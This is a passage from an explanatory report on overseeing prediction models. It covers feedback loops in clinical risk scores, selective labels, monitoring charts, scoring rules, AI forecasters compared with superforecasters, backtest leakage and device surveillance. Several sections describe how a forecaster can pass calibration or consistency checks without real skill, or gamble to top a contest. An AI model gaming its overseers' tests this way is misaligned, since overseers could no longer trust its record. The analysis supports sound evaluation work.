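Calibration does better in the radiotherapy example. A model calibrated on the old data would predict a 40% chance of survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and only 20% now survive. But van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model calibrated before deployment stays calibrated afterwards only if, for every kind of patient, either the treatment did not change or the change made no difference. A model that is calibrated both before and after deployment has therefore improved nobody's outcome, and they call it useless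 for decision-making.

That conclusion is a little too strong for practical use. The theorem assumes that only the treatment policy has changed. In the third row of the septic shock table, doctors are preventing 40 cases, but calibration still looks perfect because the infection became more dangerous at the same time. The theorem also covers only models that predict what happens under the old policy, not models that give a separate risk for each treatment.

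Retraining can remove even the miscalibration that would warn of a problem. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that uses a model to decide who may have ECMO, in which a machine oxygenates the blood outside the body. The hospital offers ECMO only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10%. The model predicts 9% for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they are refused ECMO and die. When the hospital retrains the model on these deaths, it predicts 0% for such patients and is perfectly calibrated. ECMO may meanwhile have improved enough to save some of them, but the hospital can't learn this from its data because none of them receive it.

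A prediction can also spoil the evidence about its own accuracy without changing the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* calls a prophecy *transformative* if it changes the outcome to match the prediction, and *operative* if it changes only how the outcome comes about. Suppose doctors expect a patient to die and withdraw life support, and the patient dies. With continued life support, the patient might have lived, or might have died a week later. The doctors cannot learn from the record whether they were right, because it looks the same in both cases.

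*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that an earlier prediction influenced, and looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prognosis. These patients are valuable evidence, but they may be unusual, because their doctors may have seen a sign of recovery that is not in the data.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Some decisions prevent anyone from observing the predicted outcome. If a judge detains a defendant instead of granting bail, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have returned to court. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), where "labels" is the machine-learning term for outcomes. Judges choose whom to release, so the defendants whose outcomes are known are not a random sample.

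Suppose a model gives each of 100 defendants a 30% risk of failing to return to court, and the figure is right. The judge talks to them and detains the 40 who seem least reliable, 18 of whom would have failed to return. Of the 60 released, 12 fail to return. The recorded rate is 20%, so the model seems to overestimate the risk, but only because the judge used information from the conversations that the model didn't have.

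From the records alone, the true rate could be anywhere from 12%, if none of the 40 detained defendants would have failed to return, to 52%, if all of them would have. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), which follows earlier work by Kleinberg and colleagues among others, analyzes this situation formally. When the judge sees more than the records contain, the data generally limit a model's performance only to a range. A single figure requires an assumption, such as that released and detained defendants with the same recorded details are equally likely to fail to return if released.

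Lenders face the same problem on a larger scale, because they may refuse most applicants. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines 9,780 applications to a German bank, which accepted 4,000 of them using a scorecard with 13 characteristics. Of those accepted, 169 (4.2%) defaulted. Without further assumptions, the default rate among all applicants could be anything from 1.7% to 61%.

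Banks try to fill this gap with *reject inference*, methods that estimate how refused applicants would have behaved. An earlier analysis of the German data used one of them. The re-examination concludes that the data are not enough to determine what the method is supposed to correct. It also cites Scarone and Baeza-Yates's finding that when a lender repeatedly retrains its model with such methods, accuracy can rise while recall, the share of true cases that the model catches, falls sharply.

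Leaving refused applicants out of the training data is no safer. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies a lender that publishes a model, sees repayment outcomes only for applicants who score above a threshold, and then trains the next model on those outcomes. The natural target is a stable model, one that remains the best choice on the data its own use produces. Training on accepted applicants alone can lead to a model arbitrarily far from that target.

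Medical researchers have called a version of this problem *verification bias* since at least 1983. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) discusses it for models that use an electrocardiogram to detect acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Only some patients receive the definitive test, and doctors choose them partly by how ill they look. A model checked only on tested patients can therefore look much better or worse than it is for all patients.

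Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, *contraction*, partly gets around this problem by using differences between decision-makers. Suppose one judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants, another releases 80, and the court assigns cases to them at random. An analyst starts with the lenient judge's 90 and removes the ten that the model rates as riskiest. Outcomes are known for the remaining 80, so the analyst can compare them fairly with the 80 whom the stricter judge released. If fewer of the model's 80 fail to return to court, the model's selection was better than the stricter judge's.

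Contraction does not require anyone to guess what detained defendants would have done, and it works even if judges rely on information missing from the records. But it compares a model with judges and does not show whether a predicted risk of 30% is correct. It also gives no information about defendants whom even the most lenient judge detained.

When no decision-maker has taken the risk that would reveal an outcome, expert opinion may be the only evidence available. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions prevent anyone from observing whether some patients would have recovered. It evaluates the model against the outcomes of patients for whom these are certain, and against experts' guesses for the rest. This includes the uncertain patients in the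 evaluation, but the experts may share the pessimism that led to the treatment decisions.

### Six monitors for a readmission model

A hospital that wants to monitor a performative model has to decide which measure to track and where to get the data. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares the options for a hypothetical model that predicts a patient's risk of unplanned readmission within 30 days. The doctor sees the score, then either schedules a five-day follow-up appointment or discharges the patient without one. The model gives a risk for each choice.

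They considered three criteria:

1. **Average predictive values.** The PPV and the negative predictive value (NPV, the share of unflagged patients who are not readmitted) must stay above set minimums for each choice. Doctors understand these figures, but a failure in one group of patients can hide in the average.
2. **Subgroup predictive values.** The same must hold in each of several groups chosen in advance. This needs more data at the start to set a minimum for each group, and a correction for running many tests at once.
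3. **No over-confidence in any subgroup.** A predicted risk must not be more extreme than the true one by more than a tolerance. With a tolerance of two points, patients given 80% must have a true risk of at least 78%, and patients given 20% a true risk of at most 22%.

The third criterion is the strictest and the hardest to interpret, because an alarm may mean either that the model has deteriorated or that it was never well calibrated for some small group.

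The data can come from treatments doctors chose freely or from treatments the hospital assigned at random with known probabilities. Combining the three criteria with the two sources of data gives six procedures, all variants of the CUSUM chart. The first two criteria require weighting patients. If patients like Ann have a 25% chance of getting an appointment and she gets one, her result counts four times, once for herself and once for each of three similar patients who did not get one. The third criterion needs no weights, because it compares each patient's outcome with the risk predicted for the treatment that patient received.

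| Criterion | What it requires if doctors choose | What it requires if treatment is random |
|---|---|---|
| Average predictive values | No unrecorded reasons for treatment that also affect readmission; every kind of patient sometimes gets each choice; a preliminary study of who gets treated | Every kind of patient has some chance of each choice |
| Subgroup predictive values | The same | The same |
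| No over-confidence | No unrecorded reasons for treatment that also affect readmission | Nothing further |

Feng and colleagues then simulated 4,000 patients and changed the true risks suddenly at the 500th. Each chart had at most a 10% chance of a false alarm over the whole run. The twelve settings differed in whether the change affected outcomes with or without an appointment, whether it was 10 or 20 percentage points in size, and whether it covered all patients, a group the charts were tracking (40% of patients), or a group that did not match any of the tracked groups (35%).

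In the version with free choice, the simulated doctors followed the model closely. When it predicted that an appointment would cut a patient's risk by 50 points, they scheduled one 95% of the time. The random assignment also favoured the recommended choice, but it gave the same patient an appointment only 73% of the time.

A naive chart, which tracked the observed PPV and NPV without correction, was the fastest to detect a change that covered all patients. This was partly because the observed PPV had already dropped when doctors started to act on the model, so the chart was closer to raising an alarm before anything went wrong. In other settings the naive chart was among the slowest, and an overseer could not know in advance whether it would be fast or slow.

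Among the charts that corrected for treatment, those based on the third criterion were consistently the most likely to detect the change. Their advantage tended to be largest when the change was small or affected fewer patients. Part of the reason is weighting, since a patient who gets an unlikely treatment counts many times over, which makes the first two kinds of chart noisy. The simulation also suited the third criterion, because the change moved every affected risk towards 50% and so made the model over-confident. If true risks became more extreme than the predicted ones, this criterion would not be violated at all. But the third kind of chart did better even though the researchers set the alarm limits in a way that increased the sensitivity of the first two.

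Randomising treatment sped up detection when the change affected patients with an appointment but slowed it when the change affected patients without one. When doctors chose the treatment themselves, they sent more patients home without an appointment, which produced more data about those patients. Randomisation helped the first two criteria more than the third because it made the weights less extreme.

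Feng and colleagues conclude that a hospital could reasonably monitor this model with the third criterion and ordinary records, perhaps after recalibrating it. The hospital would then need neither a randomised experiment nor a preliminary study. But the simulated doctors based their decisions only on the model's output. Real doctors also act on other things they notice, such as that a patient is confused or lives alone, and if these are not in the data, the assumption behind the recommended chart fails.

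### What it costs to find out

**Weighting by treatment probability** uses records that the hospital already has. Suppose doctors treat 80 of the 100 patients with a 40% risk of septic shock. If eight of the 20 untreated patients go into shock, each of those eight counts five times, which gives the correct figure of 40 in 100. But the estimate is based on only 20 patients, so its margin of error is about 21 points, compared with ten if all 100 had gone untreated.

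The method assumes that the records contain doctors' reasons for treating. If doctors left those 20 patients untreated because the patients looked well, and the records didn't show this, perhaps only four would go into shock, and the weights would turn this into a misleading estimate of 20 in 100. Estimating the probabilities also requires a preliminary study, which raises an ethical objection because doctors would be using the model on patients before anyone had begun to monitor it.

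This method has less data to work with as the model gets better, because doctors who trust an accurate model will treat nearly everyone it flags, leaving hardly any high-risk patients untreated. Their trust may also change over time, which would change the treatment probabilities.

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues avoid estimating these probabilities by monitoring calibration only among untreated patients. This is valid if treatment depends only on the prediction and other recorded facts. It can also work if doctors use unrecorded facts, as long as the resulting bias stays constant. Suppose untreated patients with a score of 40% always have a true risk ten points below that of all patients with that score. A 15-point rise in risk among the untreated then means a 15-point rise overall. But if doctors get better at spotting the sickest patients, the bias changes and the chart can mislead.

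Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, tested the method on real records with a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. The chart raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic when the model was kept fixed. A continually retrained version adapted and stayed well calibrated.

**Randomising treatment** removes the need to know doctors' reasons, because chance decides who is treated. It still needs enough patients in each group and staff who follow the assignment. Whether it is ethical depends on what the hospital withholds. Skipping a follow-up appointment for some patients may be acceptable if nobody is sure such appointments help, but withholding antibiotics from patients who probably have sepsis is not. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) notes that regulation and clinical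 practice can also rule out untreated comparison groups.

**An unscored comparison group** is easier to defend. The hospital withholds these patients' scores, and doctors treat them as they would without the model. In a cluster-randomised trial, doctors, wards or hospitals are randomly assigned to see the scores or not. The difference in patients' outcomes shows whether using the model helps. If the software also computes hidden scores for the comparison group, that group's outcomes show whether the predictions are right under usual care.

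In the 2023 version of *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam and colleagues call such a trial the best test of whether a model is safe to deploy. They prefer it to comparing outcomes before and after deployment because other policies may change at the same time. They also criticise US and European regulators' guidance for focusing mainly on predictive performance, because a harmful model can keep predicting well.

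The trial assumes that the two groups are alike and that doctors without the scores do not pick up new habits from colleagues who have them. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. Patients in the unscored group also lose any benefit the model brings, an ethical objection that grows stronger as evidence of a benefit accumulates.

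A hospital could instead keep a small unscored group permanently, but it would detect changes slowly. In the earlier example of patients given a 12% risk whose true risk is 18%, a sequential test needed about 200 patients to detect the error. A hospital with 500 such patients a month would see that many in under two weeks if nobody acted on the scores. If it left 5% of them unscored and could use only those, it would take eight months.

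**Silent running** means computing everyone's scores without showing them to anyone, as Tuttle and colleagues did with Epic's sepsis model. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a hospital platform for medical images that requires a silent period before any model's results reach doctors. During this period, the hospital can compare the predictions directly with outcomes under usual care. It still won't learn what would happen with no treatment, because doctors will recognise and treat many of the sick patients without the model's help.

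Testing the software with its alerts off delays its use by weeks or months, and longer if outcomes are slow to arrive. During that time the software may flag a patient whose illness the staff have missed, and nobody will be told. Withholding the flags is easier to justify while nobody knows whether they are any good. The results also apply only to the period in which the hospital collected them. To repeat the test a year later, the hospital would have to turn the alerts off again, which for a system like TREWS would mean withdrawing something that has reduced deaths.

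## What does a forecaster's track record prove?

Forecasts of weather and elections rarely change what happens, so overseers can compare them with outcomes without correcting for how people responded to the forecasts. But even a good record may reflect luck or the scoring method more than skill.

### Scores that reward honesty

A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters can expect their best score when they report the probability they really believe. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, has this property. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but reports q, the expected score is

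p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The report cannot change the first term, and the second is smallest when q = p. The plain distance between forecast and outcome lacks this property. These are the expected penalties for a forecaster who believes 70%:

| Reported probability | Plain distance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.34 | 0.25 |
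| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If forecasts are scored by their plain distance from the outcome, a forecaster does best by claiming certainty. Accuracy, the share of forecasts on the correct side of 50%, is not strictly proper either, because it gives a forecast of 51% the same credit as one of 99%. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, would use accuracy only as a sanity check.

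The logarithmic score is also proper. Its penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. If an event happens after a 1% forecast, the penalty is 4.6, and after a 0% forecast it is infinite, whereas the Brier score never exceeds 1. The logarithmic score therefore suits an overseer who most fears confident mistakes about rare disasters.

An average Brier score, where lower is better, also depends on the mix of questions. Paleka and colleagues imagine a set of 50 coin tosses and 50 events that each have a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin tosses, and scores 0.125. Another knows nothing about the rare events but lowers the coin-toss score from 0.25 to 0.15, and scores about 0.10 overall. The second forecaster ranks higher, although an insurer might much prefer the first.

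Proper scoring also stops rewarding honesty once forecasters care about finishing first. Suppose 20 questions all depend on an election that either side is equally likely to win. An honest forecaster answers 50% to each and scores 0.25, where lower is better. A gambler who picks one winner and answers every question with certainty scores either 0 or 1. The gambler's average score is twice as bad, but half the time the gambler beats every honest rival. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest admitted to something similar: "I tried to deliberately structure my answers to maximize my probability of winning". A company that tests many AI forecasters over one period and buys the top scorer may therefore get one that gambled and was lucky. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, though they could not tell whether current models gamble.

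### How many questions a comparison needs

To compare two forecasters on the same questions, an analyst subtracts one Brier score from the other on each question and averages the differences. If the true average difference is d and the differences have a standard deviation of s, a one-sided 5% test has an 80% chance of detecting it with

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × s/d)²

independent questions. With d = 0.01 and s = 0.1, that is about 600. With only 100 questions, the test would detect the difference about a quarter of the time. Halving the difference quadruples the number of questions.

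A difference of 0.01 is large enough to matter. Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports that the best language models' score improved by 0.015 in the year to October 2025, so a gain of 0.01 took about eight months.

Correlated outcomes raise the number further. If questions come in clusters of m and the differences within a cluster have a correlation of ρ, the analyst needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many questions. With 16 races on each election night and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 4, so the analyst needs about 2,500 races, or some 150 election nights.

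Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) covers just 16 races. Good Judgment sells forecasts by "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record on such questions, and Polymarket is a betting market. The superforecasters scored 0.086 and the market 0.101 (lower is better), assuming that the Democrat won the undecided race in Alaska. If the score differences were independent across races and had a standard deviation of 0.1, the gap of 0.015 would be only 0.6 standard errors.

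The 16 races were not independent, so the result is closer to one observation about the national mood than to 16 about forecasting skill. The superforecasters' whole lead over the market comes from five Democratic wins, in Iowa, Ohio, Michigan, Kansas and South Carolina, where they had given the Democrat a higher chance than the market had. If a slightly better night for Republicans had reversed all five, the market would have won by about 0.03.

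### AI forecasters and skilled people

*ForecastBench* (2024) introduced an ongoing public test made up only of questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Half of the 500 questions in each round come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and software generates the other half from databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts. In the first results, language models did worse than superforecasters.

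By July 2026, several AI systems had likely caught up with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* tests the hypothesis that each system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. It reports a p-value of 0.41 for the top system, from Cassi AI, and values between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. The tests found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between these systems and the superforecasters, but they did not show that the two were equally accurate.

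The human forecasts in the comparison are few and old. *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), recalculates the scores from the public data. Thirty-nine superforecasters answered the questions once, in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions have resolved. The AI systems answered different questions, up to 3,076 of them. To make the scores comparable, the institute subtracts the market's Brier score on each question. By that measure, Cassi's system beat the market by 0.022 and the superforecasters beat the market by 0.017. The 95% interval for the superforecasters runs from 0.002 to 0.035, so the 0.005 gap is little evidence that Cassi's system is better.

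Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and revise often. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute also warns that the comparison becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

Another problem is that forecasters see the market's price when they answer a market question. Dominus therefore asked which of 527 entries did better than somebody who simply copied the price. After correction for the number of tests, 442 did significantly worse and none did significantly better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. On the benchmark's index, where answering 50% every time gives 50 points and perfection gives 100, these were the scores on market questions:

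| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---|
| The benchmark's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The baseline models would have done better by simply repeating the number they were given. A hospital could run the same check on a risk score that uses doctors' orders as inputs by comparing it with a rule that uses only the orders.

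The forecasting platform Metaculus has a better design for comparing people with machines, because both answer the same questions. A team of ten professional forecasters competes with a team of the ten best bots. In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus chose those bots by their results on other questions and hid the professionals' forecasts from them. For each question, the score is 100 times the logarithm of the bots' probability for what happened divided by the professionals' probability. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the averages:

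| Season | Bot team against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. At −0.26, the shortfall is about 0.3%, and with a p-value of 0.935, it is no evidence that either team was better. Individually, four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every bot. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that AI systems held five of the top ten places in August in another Metaculus contest, which is open to everyone.

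The best AI forecasters are therefore about as good as skilled people on questions that resolve soon and have clear answers. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that they equal or beat top humans on such questions, but lists other kinds on which their skill is still unknown. One is the conditional forecast, such as how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. If the Democrats lose, nobody can score the forecast, just as nobody can learn what a detained defendant would have done if released.

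### Answers that leak into the test

Questions take months to resolve, so developers often *backtest*. They ask a model about past events while trying to restrict it to what people knew at the time. The answers can still reach the model in several ways.

Sometimes the choice of question reveals the answer. Someone in 2021 could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model that knows it is being tested in 2025 on resolved questions can deduce that she did not, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, had answers that could be deduced this way.

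Search engines also leak later information, even when results are filtered by date. Publishers update old pages without changing the date, sidebars show recent headlines, and later events affect how results are ranked. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and allowed only pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the virology institute that became famous during the pandemic. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested Google's date filter on 393 resolved questions and DuckDuckGo's on 389, and concluded that leaks substantially inflate measured performance.

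Extra filtering helps but does not remove every leak. In *OracleProto* (2026), 137 of 10,000 search results that had passed a filter still revealed later facts. If such results were spread evenly, a model that read 20 results per question would see at least one on about a quarter of the questions.

A model may also remember the answer from its training data. The usual check compares the model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff, and treats a better score before the cutoff as a sign of leakage. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tried a version of this check on five leading models, using only events after each model's cutoff. None of the models could have memorised those answers, yet four of the five did significantly better on the earlier events and so failed the check. They legitimately knew more about the world shortly after their cutoffs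 than about the world many months later. Zhang and Stadie proved that backtest scores alone cannot separate such knowledge from leakage, however many questions the test includes.

Even a partial leak of the outcome can greatly inflate a forecaster's track record. Suppose a model would have given 40% to an event that happened, but a half-remembered article moves its forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%. Its Brier score improves from 0.36 to 0.09, which is three quarters of the improvement it would get from knowing the outcome.

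An analyst cannot measure leakage from the backtest alone. The analyst can look for a sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff, since error should rise gradually without leakage, or compare the model with a similar one whose training ended earlier. When Zhang and Stadie applied these methods to leading models, they found one clear sign of leakage at a cutoff. Five other models that had looked suspicious under the usual check showed no significant leakage at the cutoffs tested. A suspicious backtest may therefore be sound, but the usual check cannot show whether it is.

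### Weather forecasts, scored every day

Weather services have long published forecasts and scored them within days, so they can judge AI models on live forecasts. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run an AI model operationally since February 2025, alongside its physics-based one. In July 2025 it added an AI *ensemble*, which produces many possible forecasts to show how uncertain the weather is. ECMWF reported gains over physics-based models of up to 20% on some measures, including tropical cyclone tracks for the original AI model and surface temperature for the ensemble.

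The US weather agency NOAA followed with its own AI models in December 2025. It reported better forecasts of tropical cyclone tracks at longer range but worse forecasts of intensity. A single score would have hidden that weakness, which matters to people in a storm's path.

In the 2025 Atlantic season, five-day forecasts from Google DeepMind's hurricane model missed the storm's position by about 165 nautical miles on average, compared with about 360 for the main US physics-based model. These figures come from a preliminary comparison by Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami. But the season had only 13 named storms, and successive forecasts of one storm tend to have similar errors. Daily temperature forecasts for thousands of places provide far more evidence, although their errors are also correlated between neighbouring places and days.

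Average scores can also favour forecasts that understate extremes. Suppose a storm will hit one of two towns with equal probability. The single forecast with the smallest expected squared error predicts half the storm's wind in each town, which neither will get. Many AI weather models were trained to minimise squared error, which rewards smoothing out extremes. An ensemble can instead show, for each town, strong wind in half its forecasts and weak wind in the rest.

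*Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) compared several AI models with ECMWF's physics-based model on forecasts of record heat, cold and wind. The AI models made larger errors at nearly all forecast ranges, and they predicted records too rarely. The second finding matters because errors measured only on records that happened are not enough to rank forecasters.

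If we score forecasters only on the extreme events that occurred, their best strategy is always to warn. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2017) call this the *Forecaster's Dilemma*. In an invented example, storms strike on 20 of 1,000 days. A skilled forecaster forecasts a 40% chance of a storm on 50 days, including all 20 storm days, and 0% on the rest. An alarmist forecasts 90% every day.

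| | Brier score on the 20 storm days | Brier score on all 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled forecaster | 0.36 | 0.012 |
| Alarmist | 0.01 | 0.794 |

The alarmist wins easily on the storm days because the score leaves out 980 days of false alarms. Newspapers make this comparison when they ask who predicted a disaster after it has happened. A hospital does the same if it reviews a sepsis model only on patients who developed sepsis.

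The remedy is to score every day but give more weight to the part of the forecast about extremes. For example, overseers can score the probability that wind will exceed 100 km/h, on calm days as well as stormy ones. This score is still proper. Overseers can also pick out difficult days using only what people knew beforehand.

### Passing a test without knowing anything

In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster can pass a calibration test in the long run without knowing anything about the weather. The forecaster sees only past forecasts and outcomes, and chooses each day's forecast partly at random. This works even if an opponent who knows the method chooses each day's weather to make the forecaster fail.

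The random choice is essential because an opponent who could work out the exact forecast in advance could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it sunny otherwise.

Alvaro Sandroni extended the result from calibration to any test on a finite record in *The Reproducible Properties of Correct Forecasts* (2003). If a forecaster who knows the true probabilities would pass a test at least 95% of the time, then some randomized method also passes at least 95% of the time without any knowledge, whatever the true probabilities are. In *Many Inspections Are Manipulable* (2008), Eran Shmaya proved a similar result for day-by-day forecasts over an infinite record, covering essentially every test anyone could describe.

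An overseer who requires a low Brier score makes the test unfair to experts. If the weather is truly unpredictable, even a perfect expert will have a high score and fail.

These theorems describe what a strategic forecaster could do, and an ordinary sepsis model with fixed software isn't designed to fool anyone. They matter more for predictors that adjust to recent outcomes. If the software recalibrates a model every week, its predictions can stay close to the observed event rate even after the model can no longer distinguish high-risk patients from low-risk ones. Good calibration is then evidence that the recalibration works, but only weak evidence about the model.

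One reply is to compare forecasters with each other. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) groups days by what both forecasters said and checks their forecasts against how often it rained in each group. In the earlier example of alternating wet and dry days, the forecaster who always says 50% fails this test against a rival who knows the pattern, because it rains every day that the rival says 100%. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) instead divides the probability one forecaster gave the observed outcomes by the probability the other gave them, the same kind of ratio used in Wald's sequential test. If one forecaster knows the true probabilities, the other is unlikely to win unless their forecasts are nearly the same.

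Neither method helps if both forecasters are poorly informed, because a comparison can only show which one is better informed. It therefore matters what an AI forecaster is compared with. A market price is a good choice because many people with money at stake helped set it. Hospitals rarely have anything as strong, but they can run an older model or a simple clinical score on the same patients.

The other reply is that fooling a test may take too much computation. Sandroni proved that a method for fooling each test exists, but not that anyone could carry it out. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2009) describes a test that is quick to run but that an ignorant forecaster could reliably fool only by solving problems that computer scientists believe are intractable. This restores some hope for testing in principle, but ignorant forecasters can still pass the ordinary calibration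 test with practical methods.

### Questions that resolve too late

Some forecasts concern events so far in the future that people must decide before any track record exists. An overseer can still check whether the forecasts are consistent with each other. For example, the probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 100%, and a candidate cannot be more likely to win by at least five points than by at least one.

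If a forecaster gives a 60% chance to an event happening and a 60% chance to it not happening, at least one of those probabilities is wrong by ten percentage points or more. This is a rare case in which an overseer can detect an error in specific probabilities without knowing any outcomes, although the check does not show which one is wrong.

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed such checks for systems that outperform their overseers. They asked GPT-4 to forecast sports records in successive years. A record for the fastest time can only fall, but some of GPT-4's forecasts went up and down. A model for bail decisions released some defendants only after the researchers added a crime to their records. A chess program that plays far better than any human gave opposite assessments of equivalent positions, which shows that a system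 can be extremely good on average and still make plain errors in particular cases.

Inconsistency was still common in 2026. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested a forecaster built on GPT-5.1 that could search the news. The probabilities it gave to a question and its opposite should have added up to 100%, but the average squared error was 0.047, which corresponds to a total about 22 percentage points off. The system answered each question separately, so nothing forced the answers to agree.

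More consistent forecasters tend to be more accurate. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues measured inconsistency by how much a trader could earn for certain by betting against the forecasts. If a forecaster gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning, the trader can sell it a 60p bet on each party that pays £1 if that party wins. The trader collects £1.20 and pays out at most £1. Among the language-model forecasters they tested, the more consistent ones tended to have better Brier scores once the outcomes were known. The check could therefore help rank forecasters years before their questions resolve, if the same relation holds for distant events, which nobody can yet confirm.

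But a forecaster can be consistent and wrong. Someone who is certain that the losing candidate will win can give a perfectly coherent set of probabilities. Yuan and colleagues showed how loose the connection is by trying several ways to repair the GPT-5.1 forecasts, on 1,587 questions that resolved later:

| Repair | Change in Brier score | Change in inconsistency (totals that should be 100%) |
|---|---|---|
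| Move to the nearest consistent numbers | −2.8% | −100% |
| Ask an untrained language model to reconcile them | +4.0% | −100% |
| Combine ten separate runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| Train a model to reconcile them, using the reasoning behind each forecast | −9.3% | −86% |

The untrained model removed every inconsistency but made the forecasts less accurate. The trained model left some inconsistencies but improved accuracy the most, though its gain shrank to 2.7% without the written reasoning. An overseer who rewards only consistency would therefore choose the untrained model's less accurate forecasts, and a developer who knows that overseers use consistency checks can pass them without improving any forecasts.

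## What have medical device surveillance records caught and missed?

Medical device regulators mostly wait for somebody to report that a device has gone wrong, whereas weather services compare every forecast with the weather that followed. In the United States, these reports go into the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience database (MAUDE). Babic and colleagues call it the agency's central tool for tracking the safety of AI devices on the market. Its reports on AI devices deal mostly with wrong measurements, faulty equipment and users' mistakes. A risk score could be too low for thousands of patients without a single report of it appearing in the database.

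### Who must report what

US rules require manufacturers, importers and facilities that use devices, such as hospitals, to report certain events. A manufacturer must report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if the malfunction would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone if it happened again. It normally has 30 days to report, or five if it has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. Doctors and patients can report voluntarily through an FDA service called MedWatch, which Hardian Health's *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?* describes as "rather clunky and outdated".

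A report describes one event, usually involving one patient. It has fields for the date, the place, the reporter's occupation and whether the event was a malfunction, an injury or a death. This format suits the products regulators first designed the system for, such as stents and hip implants. If an implant breaks, the surgeon can see the break and the manufacturer can examine the pieces.

An adverse event gets reported only if someone notices it, connects it with the device and knows where to send the report. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* says that people often fail at each of these steps, and that many workplaces have a culture of not reporting.

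### Nine hundred reports

Babic and colleagues searched MAUDE for reports from 2010 to 2023 on AI devices that the FDA had cleared in those years. Their sample had 823 devices and 943 reports. Of the reports, 857 (91%) described malfunctions, 84 described injuries and two described deaths.

Both death reports concerned a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app, and neither was evidence against it. In November 2018 a user's wife told the manufacturer that her husband had died but made clear that the monitor had nothing to do with it. In February 2019 another user's family reported a death but said that the user had many health problems, and nothing suggested that the monitor was involved. Under FDA rules, a report should count as a death only if the reporter believes the device caused or may have caused it. Someone who counted the entries without reading them would therefore find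 two deaths, although the reports describe none due to the device.

Most of the reports concern very few products. A laboratory system that identifies microbes accounts for 319, and the glucose monitor for 275. Babic and colleagues state that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. The 98% figure is hard to reconcile with their own table of 20 product types, in which the four largest types account for 776 reports, or 82%. By either figure, MAUDE contains almost nothing about most AI devices.

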